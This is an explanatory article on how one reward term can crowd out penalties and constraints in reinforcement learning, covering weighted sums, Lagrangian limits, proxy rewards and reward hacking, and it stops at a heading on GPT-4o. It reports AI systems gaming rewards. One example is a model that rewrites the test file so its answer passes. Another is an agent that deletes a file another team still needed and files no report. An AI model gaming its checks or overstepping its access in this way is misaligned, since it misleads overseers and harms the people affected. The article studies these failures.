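# When one reward term crowds out penalties and constraints in reinforcement learning

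## What does it mean for one reward term to crowd out the others?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Designers usually care about more than one thing, so the score tends to combine a main reward for doing the task with penalties, limits or smaller rewards that should shape how the system does it. Crowding out happens when one part of the score, the dominant term, comes to decide the behaviour alone, and a secondary term loses its influence. The training code may still compute the secondary term at every step, but the system would behave much the same without it.

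Suppose a delivery robot earns points for every parcel and loses points for every collision. After training, it races through busy corridors and hits people. The collision penalty may have been too small, the training may have made poor use of it, or the trained robot may disregard it in situations where slowing down would earn more points. Finding out which of these happened requires some knowledge of how the training works, because the collisions alone don't show it.

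### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. At first the policy is practically random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, training moves the policy towards heating a cold room and leaving the heater off in a warm one. The designers supply only the reward and don't write the policy themselves. In larger systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its millions or billions of parameters in a similar way.

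A single reward can mislead, because actions have delayed consequences. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense group of users brings high reward right now, but the battery is low, and flying off to recharge would bring more over the whole mission. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

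G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The training objective is the expected return, the average of G over all the ways a run could go. A penalty enters this average like any other number, so the rewards for forty parcels can more than offset the penalty for one collision on the same run.

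To improve the policy, a common family of algorithms (policy gradient methods) lets it act, records the results, and changes the parameters so that actions with good results become more probable. How good a result is depends on what the policy would normally achieve. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard measure, the advantage:

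A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average return from that state under the current policy. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. Crowding out can happen because the advantage is a single number. If the robot takes a short cut, bumps into someone and still finishes well above its usual total, the update makes both the short cut and the bump more probable.

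### Training a language model in the same way

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. Lambert describes a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, usually without discounting.

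In each pass through the loop, the training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the model samples several answers, and a scorer gives each answer a number. The algorithm then updates the model to make the higher-scoring answers more probable.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes two main sources of the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code.

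Many recent systems use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It does without a separate estimate of V(s) and compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of four answers score 1 and two score 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers get an advantage of +1 and the bad ones get −1. When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and then normalize the sum, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). An answer that is correct but badly formatted can then get the same advantage as one that is wrong but well formatted.

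### Why objectives have several terms, and how to combine them

Most practical problems involve trade-offs. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, mention reservoir operators, who care about electricity, irrigation and flood risk, and doctors, who weigh a treatment's effectiveness against its side effects. For language models, the goals typically include accuracy, format, length and safety. There are four common ways to include such goals in training.

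The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, also known as scalarization, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. A baseline in *OrderGrad* (2026), for example, scores an answer as correctness (1 or 0) minus 0.2 times its length as a share of the permitted maximum. In the experiment, the length penalty hurt performance and the outputs collapsed, even though the longest correct answer still scores 0.8. The dominant term is the one that actually determines the behaviour, which may not be the one with the largest weight.

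A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions of outputs differ, and β sets the price. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. Some developers leave the charge out altogether: *LANG* (2026), a method for reasoning in many languages, sets β to zero and describes this as common practice.

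Designers can also set a limit, such as at most one collision per hundred trips, and ask for the highest reward within it. Lagrangian methods turn this constrained problem back into a penalty, but its weight, the Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy is under it. Designers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty in advance, which is hard. With a fixed weight, a small penalty leaves the constraint seriously violated and a large one tends to cause oscillations, as *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) points out.

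The last option is to keep the objectives separate. The algorithm then tracks one return for each goal and can produce a set of policies with different trade-offs for people to choose from. Hayes and colleagues argue for this partly because a single total hides the reasons for a decision. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase. A single total can show only that swerving would have lowered the expected score by 3.451. Separate totals could show that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase, but with a 0.5% higher chance of running into the dog.

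Hayes and colleagues also write that engineers usually instead assign numbers to events, train the system, watch what it does, then change the numbers and retrain until the behaviour looks acceptable. They call this process semi-blind. Doubling the weight on power output, for instance, does not necessarily double the power, because outcomes can respond non-linearly to weights. This is one reason crowding out can surprise people who chose every weight themselves.

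### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

However the reward terms are combined, training uses a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. They have little choice, because human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and nobody has a formula for truthfulness or safety. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy. They define reward hacking as optimization shifting the policy towards outputs that score high on r̃ while r* gets worse.

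To detect reward hacking, researchers need some access to the true objective. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles whose solutions a program can check exactly. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file holds the test that determines the reward. Because the model can edit both files, it can rewrite the test so that it always passes. Reward hacking can then be defined precisely as a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0. Open-ended answers have no such check, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training score with the unanimous verdict of three stronger models, which it treats as a better reference but not as the truth.

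Reward hacking often develops gradually. Early in training, answers usually improve as the proxy score rises. With enough further training, the proxy score can keep rising while the true objective falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the true objective.

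Crowding out and reward hacking can overlap, but they are different problems. A system with a single reward can hack it with no other term to crowd out, and a secondary term can lose its influence even when every term measures exactly what it should. The two problems overlap when the secondary term was meant to cover something the main reward leaves out. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a case that resembles this overlap, from trials by the AI safety firm Gray Swan. An agent asked to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Across the models tested, the rate of such reward hacking ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. These figures describe behaviour, and they do not show whether the training objective rewarded carelessness or the models failed to learn caution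 that would have been rewarded.

### Three places where a secondary term can lose its influence

The objective itself may favour ignoring a penalty. Suppose the delivery robot's designers set the collision penalty so low that a reckless robot earns more total reward than a careful one, even with every collision penalised. The best policy for this objective, meaning the one with the highest expected return, is then a reckless one, and an algorithm that finds it has worked correctly. This is one of a wider group of failures that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats as specification gaming, where flawed rewards or training data give the system an incentive that its designers did not intend.

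Even when the collision penalty is high enough that a careful robot would score highest, the penalty can have too little influence on learning. The robot gets points for parcels every few minutes, while collisions are rare in practice runs and their penalty is mixed in with everything else the robot scored that day. Nearly every update therefore reflects parcels. The robot settles into fast driving early, rarely tries driving carefully, and is still driving fast when training ends. Liu and colleagues observed something similar in language models. When one reward is much easier to obtain than another, the model often maximizes the easier one regardless of the assigned weights.

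The trained policy may also neglect the penalty even though the objective is sound and the penalty did shape learning. The robot might slow down for people on ordinary rounds but drive straight into a crowd when it has a long queue of parcels, even though waiting would have brought more total reward under its own objective. This pattern would resemble what psychologists call goal shielding, in which commitment to one goal suppresses competing goals.

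A sound objective can produce a bad policy through goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that competently pursues an unintended goal, one that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. In a well-known example, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a video game agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, reaching the end of the level was closely correlated with getting the coin, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The robot could go wrong in a similar way if the fastest routes in training happened to be empty of people. "Take the fastest route" and "take the fastest safe route" would then have earned the same points, so the data would not have favoured the safer rule. A trained policy could also neglect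 safety under conditions that the robot met many times in training.

A weak learning signal and neglect by the trained policy can look alike, since both leave the robot with fewer points than it could have had. They differ in what the robot has learned. If the penalty barely affected the updates, the robot should be careless in nearly all conditions. If it brakes for people on quiet days but not under a heavy load, it has learned the response and fails to use it.

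The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When the objective favours neglect, the designers have to change the objective, for example by raising the penalty or replacing it with a limit. A better algorithm would only find the reckless policy sooner. When the learning signal is weak, the designers can keep the objective and improve the algorithm. The boundary is not strict, since Liu and colleagues also had success with granting the easier reward only once the harder one had reached a threshold, which changes the objective to repair the learning. Neglect by the trained policy may persist after both remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this type of failure can occur even with a perfectly specified reward. Fixing it may require finding the situations in which the neglect appears and training on them.

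It is harder to diagnose why a large system neglects a secondary goal than why a toy one does. In a small simulated warehouse, a researcher can calculate the best policy and check whether it avoids collisions, but nobody can do this for a language model. A researcher can still test individual cases by taking a situation in which the model neglected the secondary goal, writing a response that respects it, and scoring both responses with the training objective. If the careful response scores higher, the objective did not favour neglect in that situation, and the cause must lie in the learning process or the trained policy.

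## When does a weighted sum make the best policy ignore a secondary goal?

The best policy under a weighted sum may ignore a secondary goal, depending on the weights and on which combinations of results are possible. Both are easy to calculate in a small problem.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose there are n rewards, and Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of a policy π on the i-th one. With weights wᵢ, the policy's total is

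J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π)

Only the ratios between the weights affect how policies rank, since doubling every weight just doubles every total. Each ratio sets how much of one goal makes up for a loss on another. If a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses 1.9, then 1.9 deliveries make up for one collision. A robot that makes 20 deliveries and hits 10 people finishes with 1 point, which is more than the 0 it would get by staying parked.

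Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this kind of comparison to check published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half the trip and then crashes. The crash earned the higher total in seven of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals. They then worked out how many kilometres per collision would make driving exactly as good as staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American teenager and still score as well as staying parked.

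One defence of low penalties is that a car that still drives badly would learn not to move if the penalty were high. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

The effect of a weight also depends on how often the policy can collect the reward. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward M, and the proxy mistakenly gives M/20 for being at an intermediate step. The policy with the highest average reward stays at the intermediate step and keeps collecting M/20. It never goes on to the goal, because that would commit it to a very long time in another state and lower its average reward.

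### Three ways to drive

Suppose the delivery robot can learn to drive carefully, fast or somewhere in between. It earns 1 point for each delivery and loses c points for each collision. The table gives average results per shift and the total score at several values of c. The last row is for a robot that tosses a coin before each shift to choose between fast and careful driving.

| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | c = 1 | c = 1.9 | c = 2 | c = 2.1 | c = 3 |
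|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Middling | 8.8 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 7.85 | 7.8 | 7.75 | 7.3 |
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8.1 | 8 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Coin toss | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.05 | 8 | 7.95 | 7.5 |

With a collision penalty of c, the fast robot scores 10 − c per shift and the careful one scores 8, so driving fast is the best policy until c exceeds 2. A penalty of 1.9 lowers the fast robot's score by 1.9 points per shift, but it still collides as often as it would with no penalty. Raising the penalty to 2.1 makes careful driving the best policy, which eliminates the collisions.

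The middling policy never has the highest total, because it beats careful driving only when c is below 1.6 and fast driving only when c is above 2.4. Designers who would accept one collision every two shifts therefore cannot get this policy with any penalty. That matters little here, because the coin toss gives 0.2 more deliveries with the same number of collisions. But no penalty makes the coin toss the single best policy either. Its total is the average of the fast and careful totals, so it can never exceed the higher of the two, and at c = 2 all three are equal.

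If the middling robot made 9.4 deliveries instead of 8.8, it would beat careful driving for c below 2.8 and fast driving for c above 1.2, so the compromise would be the best policy for c between 1.2 and 2.8. Adding rewards together eliminates only the compromises that do no better than a mixture of the extremes.

### Corners and the convex envelope

The same thing happens in general, and is easiest to see on a graph with deliveries on one axis, safety on the other, and each policy as a point. A policy is on the Pareto front if every policy that does better on one goal does worse on the other. For given weights, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Increasing the total moves this line outwards, and the best policy is the last point the line touches.

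A straight line moving in from outside can touch only the convex envelope, the outline a rubber band would make around the points, so it never reaches a point in a dent, such as the middling robot. Where the envelope has flat sides, the line nearly always touches at a corner. A small change in the weights tilts the line slightly but usually leaves it at the same corner, until the weights reach a critical ratio and the line jumps to the next corner. This is why a penalty can have no effect over a wide range of weights and then suddenly change the best policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that weighted sums are simple and intuitive but cannot always express what users prefer.

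Randomized policies fill in the dents. The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy in such a process by its occupancy measure η(s, a), which is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The expected return is then

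J(π) = sum over all s and a of η(s, a) × R(s, a)

If one policy takes a shortcut 60 times and another takes it 20 times, a robot that chooses between them with a coin toss at the start takes it 40 times on average. Mixing policies this way mixes their occupancy measures and returns in the same proportions. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The robot can get the same average results by randomizing at each step instead, with each action's probability equal to its frequency in the mixture divided by the total for that state.

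The set of achievable returns is therefore convex too. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular, and had blamed weighted sums for missing good compromises. With randomization, every point on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of weights. Hayes and colleagues also note that mixtures of the policies that are optimal under weighted sums are enough to cover the whole front.

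### Why this may not help a trained network

A compromise can be optimal for some weights without being the only optimum. Lu and colleagues show that almost all weights pick a corner. Only weights exactly perpendicular to a flat side make the mixtures along it optimal, and then all the points on that side tie. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) add in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that such ties leave the training target ambiguous and can make the learned policy jump when preferences change slightly.

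Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a robot that monitors two regions and passes through a base to get from one to the other. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. Suppose the designers instead give the robot 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed reward for each step in a region. If both regions' rewards are less than 1, the best policy returns to the base whenever it can and spends too little time in the regions. If one region's reward is more than 1 and more than the other's, the robot stays there forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy gets the same total, so the objective does not favor the right one. The problem remains when an algorithm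 adjusts the rewards during training.

Gradient steps make matters worse, as the delivery robot shows. Let p be the probability that it drives fast on a given shift. Its expected total is

p(10 − c) + (1 − p) × 8 = 8 + p(2 − c)

The slope with respect to p is 2 − c for every p, so the expected gradient pushes p towards 1 when c = 1.9 and towards 0 when c = 2.1. When c is exactly 2, the slope is zero. Nothing pulls p towards one half, and where it ends up depends on random variation in the samples. Lu and colleagues therefore add a concave bonus for randomized actions, which changes the objective so that a mixture can score highest.

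Designers could train a fast network and a careful one separately, then toss a coin to choose which one runs each shift. Averaging the two networks' parameters would not work, because Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee for mixtures applies to averages of policies, not of parameters. The coin toss may also be unacceptable, because it keeps the average at 0.5 collisions per shift but still exposes people in the corridor to a fast robot on fast shifts.

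Some evidence suggests that weights are poor controls for language models too. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In their GRPO runs with fixed weights, cutting the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 and raising the other two to 0.375 barely changed average accuracy, which went from 83.2% to 83.7%, while average length fell from 701 to 650 tokens. They argue that fixed weights miss good trade-offs because the objectives depend on the network's parameters in a non-convex way. But this doesn't prove that the set of achievable trade-offs is itself non-convex, because the three goals may have conflicted very little on these problems.

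### Fixed penalties in place of firm limits

Sometimes a requirement is non-negotiable, so the designers don't want a trade-off. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is then usually the wrong tool, and that designers should state the limit and solve the constrained problem. Their first reason is that the penalized and constrained problems can have different solutions. In their example, the goal is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. Here cos x represents the error on the main task, and sin x represents the quantity under the limit.

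Take ε = 0.6. Increasing x reduces the error, so the answer is the largest permitted x, about 0.64, where cos x is 0.8. With a fixed penalty, the problem is instead to minimize

cos x + c sin x

The minimum is at x = π/2 for every c below 1, where the error is 0 but sin x is 1, far over the limit. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and the error is 1, the worst possible. The two ends tie at c = 1, so no coefficient puts the minimum at the correct answer, x = 0.64. Even the Lagrange multiplier for the constrained problem, 0.75, fails as a fixed penalty coefficient. With c = 0.75, the penalized error is 1 at x = 0, 0.75 at x = π/2, and 1.25 at the correct answer, the highest value in the range.

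Randomization would weaken this example. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise keeps the average of sin x at 0.6 and reduces the average error to 0.4, half that of the constrained answer. The example is therefore strongest when the limit must hold every time, not just on average, as when a single model has to fit into a phone's memory.

The second reason is that finding a good coefficient can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its weights to be active, give or take one percentage point. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Repeated bisection between these values gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, at a coefficient of 0.221. The search took seven full training runs in total. The coefficient had a gradual effect here,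 so a suitable value existed and the difficulty was finding it. Missing the target had little effect on training accuracy, which was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, even with only a quarter of the weights active.

Missing the target did more harm in another of their experiments, in which a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty coefficients they tried hit the target. The 14 smallest left the probability between 50% and about 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. The closest coefficient that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy, while a model exactly at the limit reached 84%. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable coefficient.

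Their third reason concerns accountability. A constrained problem states the level that the system must meet, so anyone can check whether it does, and relaxing the requirement means visibly changing that number. A penalized problem states no such level, so lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. For the delivery robot, changing the coefficient from 2.1 to 1.9 in a settings file would take collisions from none to one per shift. Changing a stated limit from zero to one would be much harder to overlook. This argument holds even where some coefficient would give exactly the right policy, but it is partly about how teams work. A team that always published its collision rate would avoid much of the problem, and Ramirez and colleagues agree that the level reached can still be measured under a penalty.

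They think penalties may work better than constraints for soft preferences, regularizers and cases with several competing objectives, and they accept that a fixed penalty is often an adequate baseline. If the problem is convex and the designers know the right coefficients, the constrained solution also minimizes the weighted sum. Their criticism does not cover classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations of a limit. They also acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data. Their experiments are small and involve no reinforcement learning, so the evidence that their claim applies to trained agents is mainly the geometric argument.

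### When the objective leaves something out

Leaving a goal out of a weighted sum gives it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the effect in a simple model where people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot optimizes an objective that includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

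One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 to each and nothing to the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

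In this example, a small weight would have a milder effect than a missing term. If diversity and well-being each had a weight of 0.1, the best allocation would give each about 0.7, because the trade-off curve bulges outwards and has no flat sides. The theorem therefore covers missing terms and does not show that every small term loses all its influence.

Driving an attribute to its minimum might be tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also establish conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute that the objective omits must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns on each attribute can create these conditions. The result assumes that lowering one attribute always frees resources for another, which is not true of every secondary goal.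 They propose either holding the omitted attributes constant, which is hard if nobody has listed them, or letting people update the objective regularly before the damage becomes large.

An objective can also include every goal and still have the wrong weights. Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why training on such a proxy can end in overoptimization. In the space of occupancy measures, a reward function is the direction in which its return increases fastest. Suppose the true and proxy rewards point in directions less than 90 degrees apart. While the policy is inside the polytope, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true return. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and has to continue along it, in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true return starts to fall. The direction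 changes again at each further face, so the true return can also start to fall there.

A small error in the weights can change the best policy. Suppose one collision should cancel out three deliveries, but the designers set c to 1.9. On a graph of deliveries against collisions, the true and proxy reward directions are only about nine degrees apart. Yet the proxy favors fast driving, which scores 7 points under the true reward, over careful driving, which scores 8.

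Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are by generating small artificial environments, including grids and random decision processes, with pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems. Falls were less likely when the two rewards were closer together.

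*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites both papers among works that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the risks of a flawed objective. Karwowski and colleagues limit it with an exact rule for when to stop training. The designers set an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the occupancy measure becomes too small to guarantee that the true return is still rising. The rule prevented every fall in true return in their experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designers set the bound too low, the policy can end up as bad as it would without early stopping.

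## What have wrongly weighted rewards done in trained systems?

A wrong weight can make a reckless policy score highest, but it does harm only if training finds that policy or one close to it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when this happens by training agents on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards and scoring the results with the true reward. The proxies covered four simulations: road traffic in which the policy drives some of the cars, a COVID outbreak in which it sets the level of social distancing, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

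### Right ingredients, wrong proportions

Four of the nine proxies are misweightings, which include the same goals as the true reward but give one too little weight. The other five either replace a goal with a different measure of it or measure it in only part of the system. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Simulation | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
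|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty for health costs too small | Weight | No | No |
| COVID | Political costs left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
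| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Measure | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, but in only one of the four misweightings. On these figures, weighting the terms wrongly looks less dangerous than choosing the wrong measure, possibly because a moderate change in the weights often leaves the same policy optimal.

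The count probably understates the problem, though. Pan and colleagues classify the COVID case as a wrong measure, but leaving political costs out of the reward amounts to giving them a weight of zero. The Riverraid result also depends on whether network size or training time increases. Larger networks did no harm there, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the misweighted reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept rising.

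The traffic results are mixed too. In a separate test of whether software can detect bad policies, one of the three researchers labelled policies acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. With misweighted rewards, 7 of 10 policies were labelled problematic on a road with a merge, and 9 of 12 on a road that narrows from four lanes to one. The labels are relative and exclude ambiguous policies, so they don't contradict the table, but they make it hard to call either misweighting harmless.

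### What grew, and what shifted suddenly

Pan and colleagues studied the effect of increasing optimization power, by which they mean the range of policies that training can effectively search. They increased it mainly by making the networks wider and deeper, which multiplied the number of parameters by 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. They also tried longer training, more precise actions and better observations.

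Larger networks typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. With more precise driving or more infection testing, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, though only slightly in the COVID case. In these cases the proxy barely distinguished the better policy from the worse one, so it mostly failed to discourage neglect rather than favouring it.

The clearest sudden shift occurred in the merging task, where the policy drives a car joining a highway from an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

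Keeping one car on the ramp can raise the proxy score, which is the average speed. Suppose 20 cars all travel at 27 metres per second after the merge, for an average of 27. If one car instead stays stopped on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. A small network may not find this solution, so a designer who extrapolated from small networks would expect larger ones to merge well too.

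In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. It kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did better on health and the economy. But it restricted people's lives when they could see few signs of infection, which may provoke unrest, and the proxy did not penalize that.

Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably screen out bad proxies. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which reused several of these simulations, explains why. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Training then moves the policy towards behaviour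 that ordinary drivers never show, where the correlation can break down.

Later work is mixed on whether more capable systems do worse. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see and tests they can't. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest had one. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models and a better reward both reduced hacking, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% in the best condition. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the reference judges than a smaller policy did, but the share of newly credited points that the judges rejected grew about as fast.

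These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. *SpecBench* compares finished models that differ in many ways, while Pan and colleagues kept the proxy fixed and varied how well training could search for a high score. A stronger model can be better at both the real task and finding gaps in the reward.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) later found a similar sudden shift in one coding environment, where visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, along with measurable signs that the model could predict what the evaluator would accept. Pan and colleagues warned that such shifts come with little notice, but *SimHack* (2026) can give some warning by using reference runs to predict when hacking will become detectable in a new run. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes, learning rates, numbers of sampled answers and prompt orders, though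 the method helps only developers who already have comparable runs.

### How often a car may crash before parking scores higher

Pan and colleagues could measure the damage because they had written the true reward themselves. Designers of self-driving cars have no such formula, but they can still compare driving with staying parked, as Knox and colleagues did. The two break even at the success rate p that gives them the same expected score:

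G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a trip, and the crash again happens halfway to the destination.

One of the reward functions Knox and colleagues examined comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second limit runs out.

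| Outcome | Time steps | Time penalty | Other reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835

A car that crashes on about one crossing in six, or roughly once every 110 metres, therefore scores as well as a car that stays still.

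The collision penalty is 10 and the reward is 1, but the result also depends on the small time penalty. In scenarios where something blocks the car's view, the time limit is 60 seconds, so a car that stays parked loses 3 points. If nothing else changed, the break-even rate would drop to fewer than two successful crossings per crash. The collision penalty would have to be around 180,000 for the car to break even at one collision per 2,000 kilometres, which is about the rate that Knox and colleagues' comparison implies for a drunk American teenager.

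The strictest of the nine driving rewards breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. The seven that rank a crash above staying parked have no break-even point. One of them, published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the penalty for a collision is the damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.00002. Wrecking the car therefore loses only as many points as 0.02 millimetres of progress earns. On a trip of one kilometre, a crash halfway scores about 501 points and staying parked scores 0.

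A car that completes the trip still scores more (1,003) than one that crashes, because a crash ends the episode and forfeits the remaining distance. A car that can drive perfectly therefore has a reason to avoid crashes. But if a car can't drive safely, the reward never favours stopping, and riskier driving scores higher whenever it gains more than the extra crashes forfeit.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, though Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same overall conclusion. One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The researchers assessed the reward functions, not the crash records of cars trained on them.

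### The extra reward signal in GPT-4o

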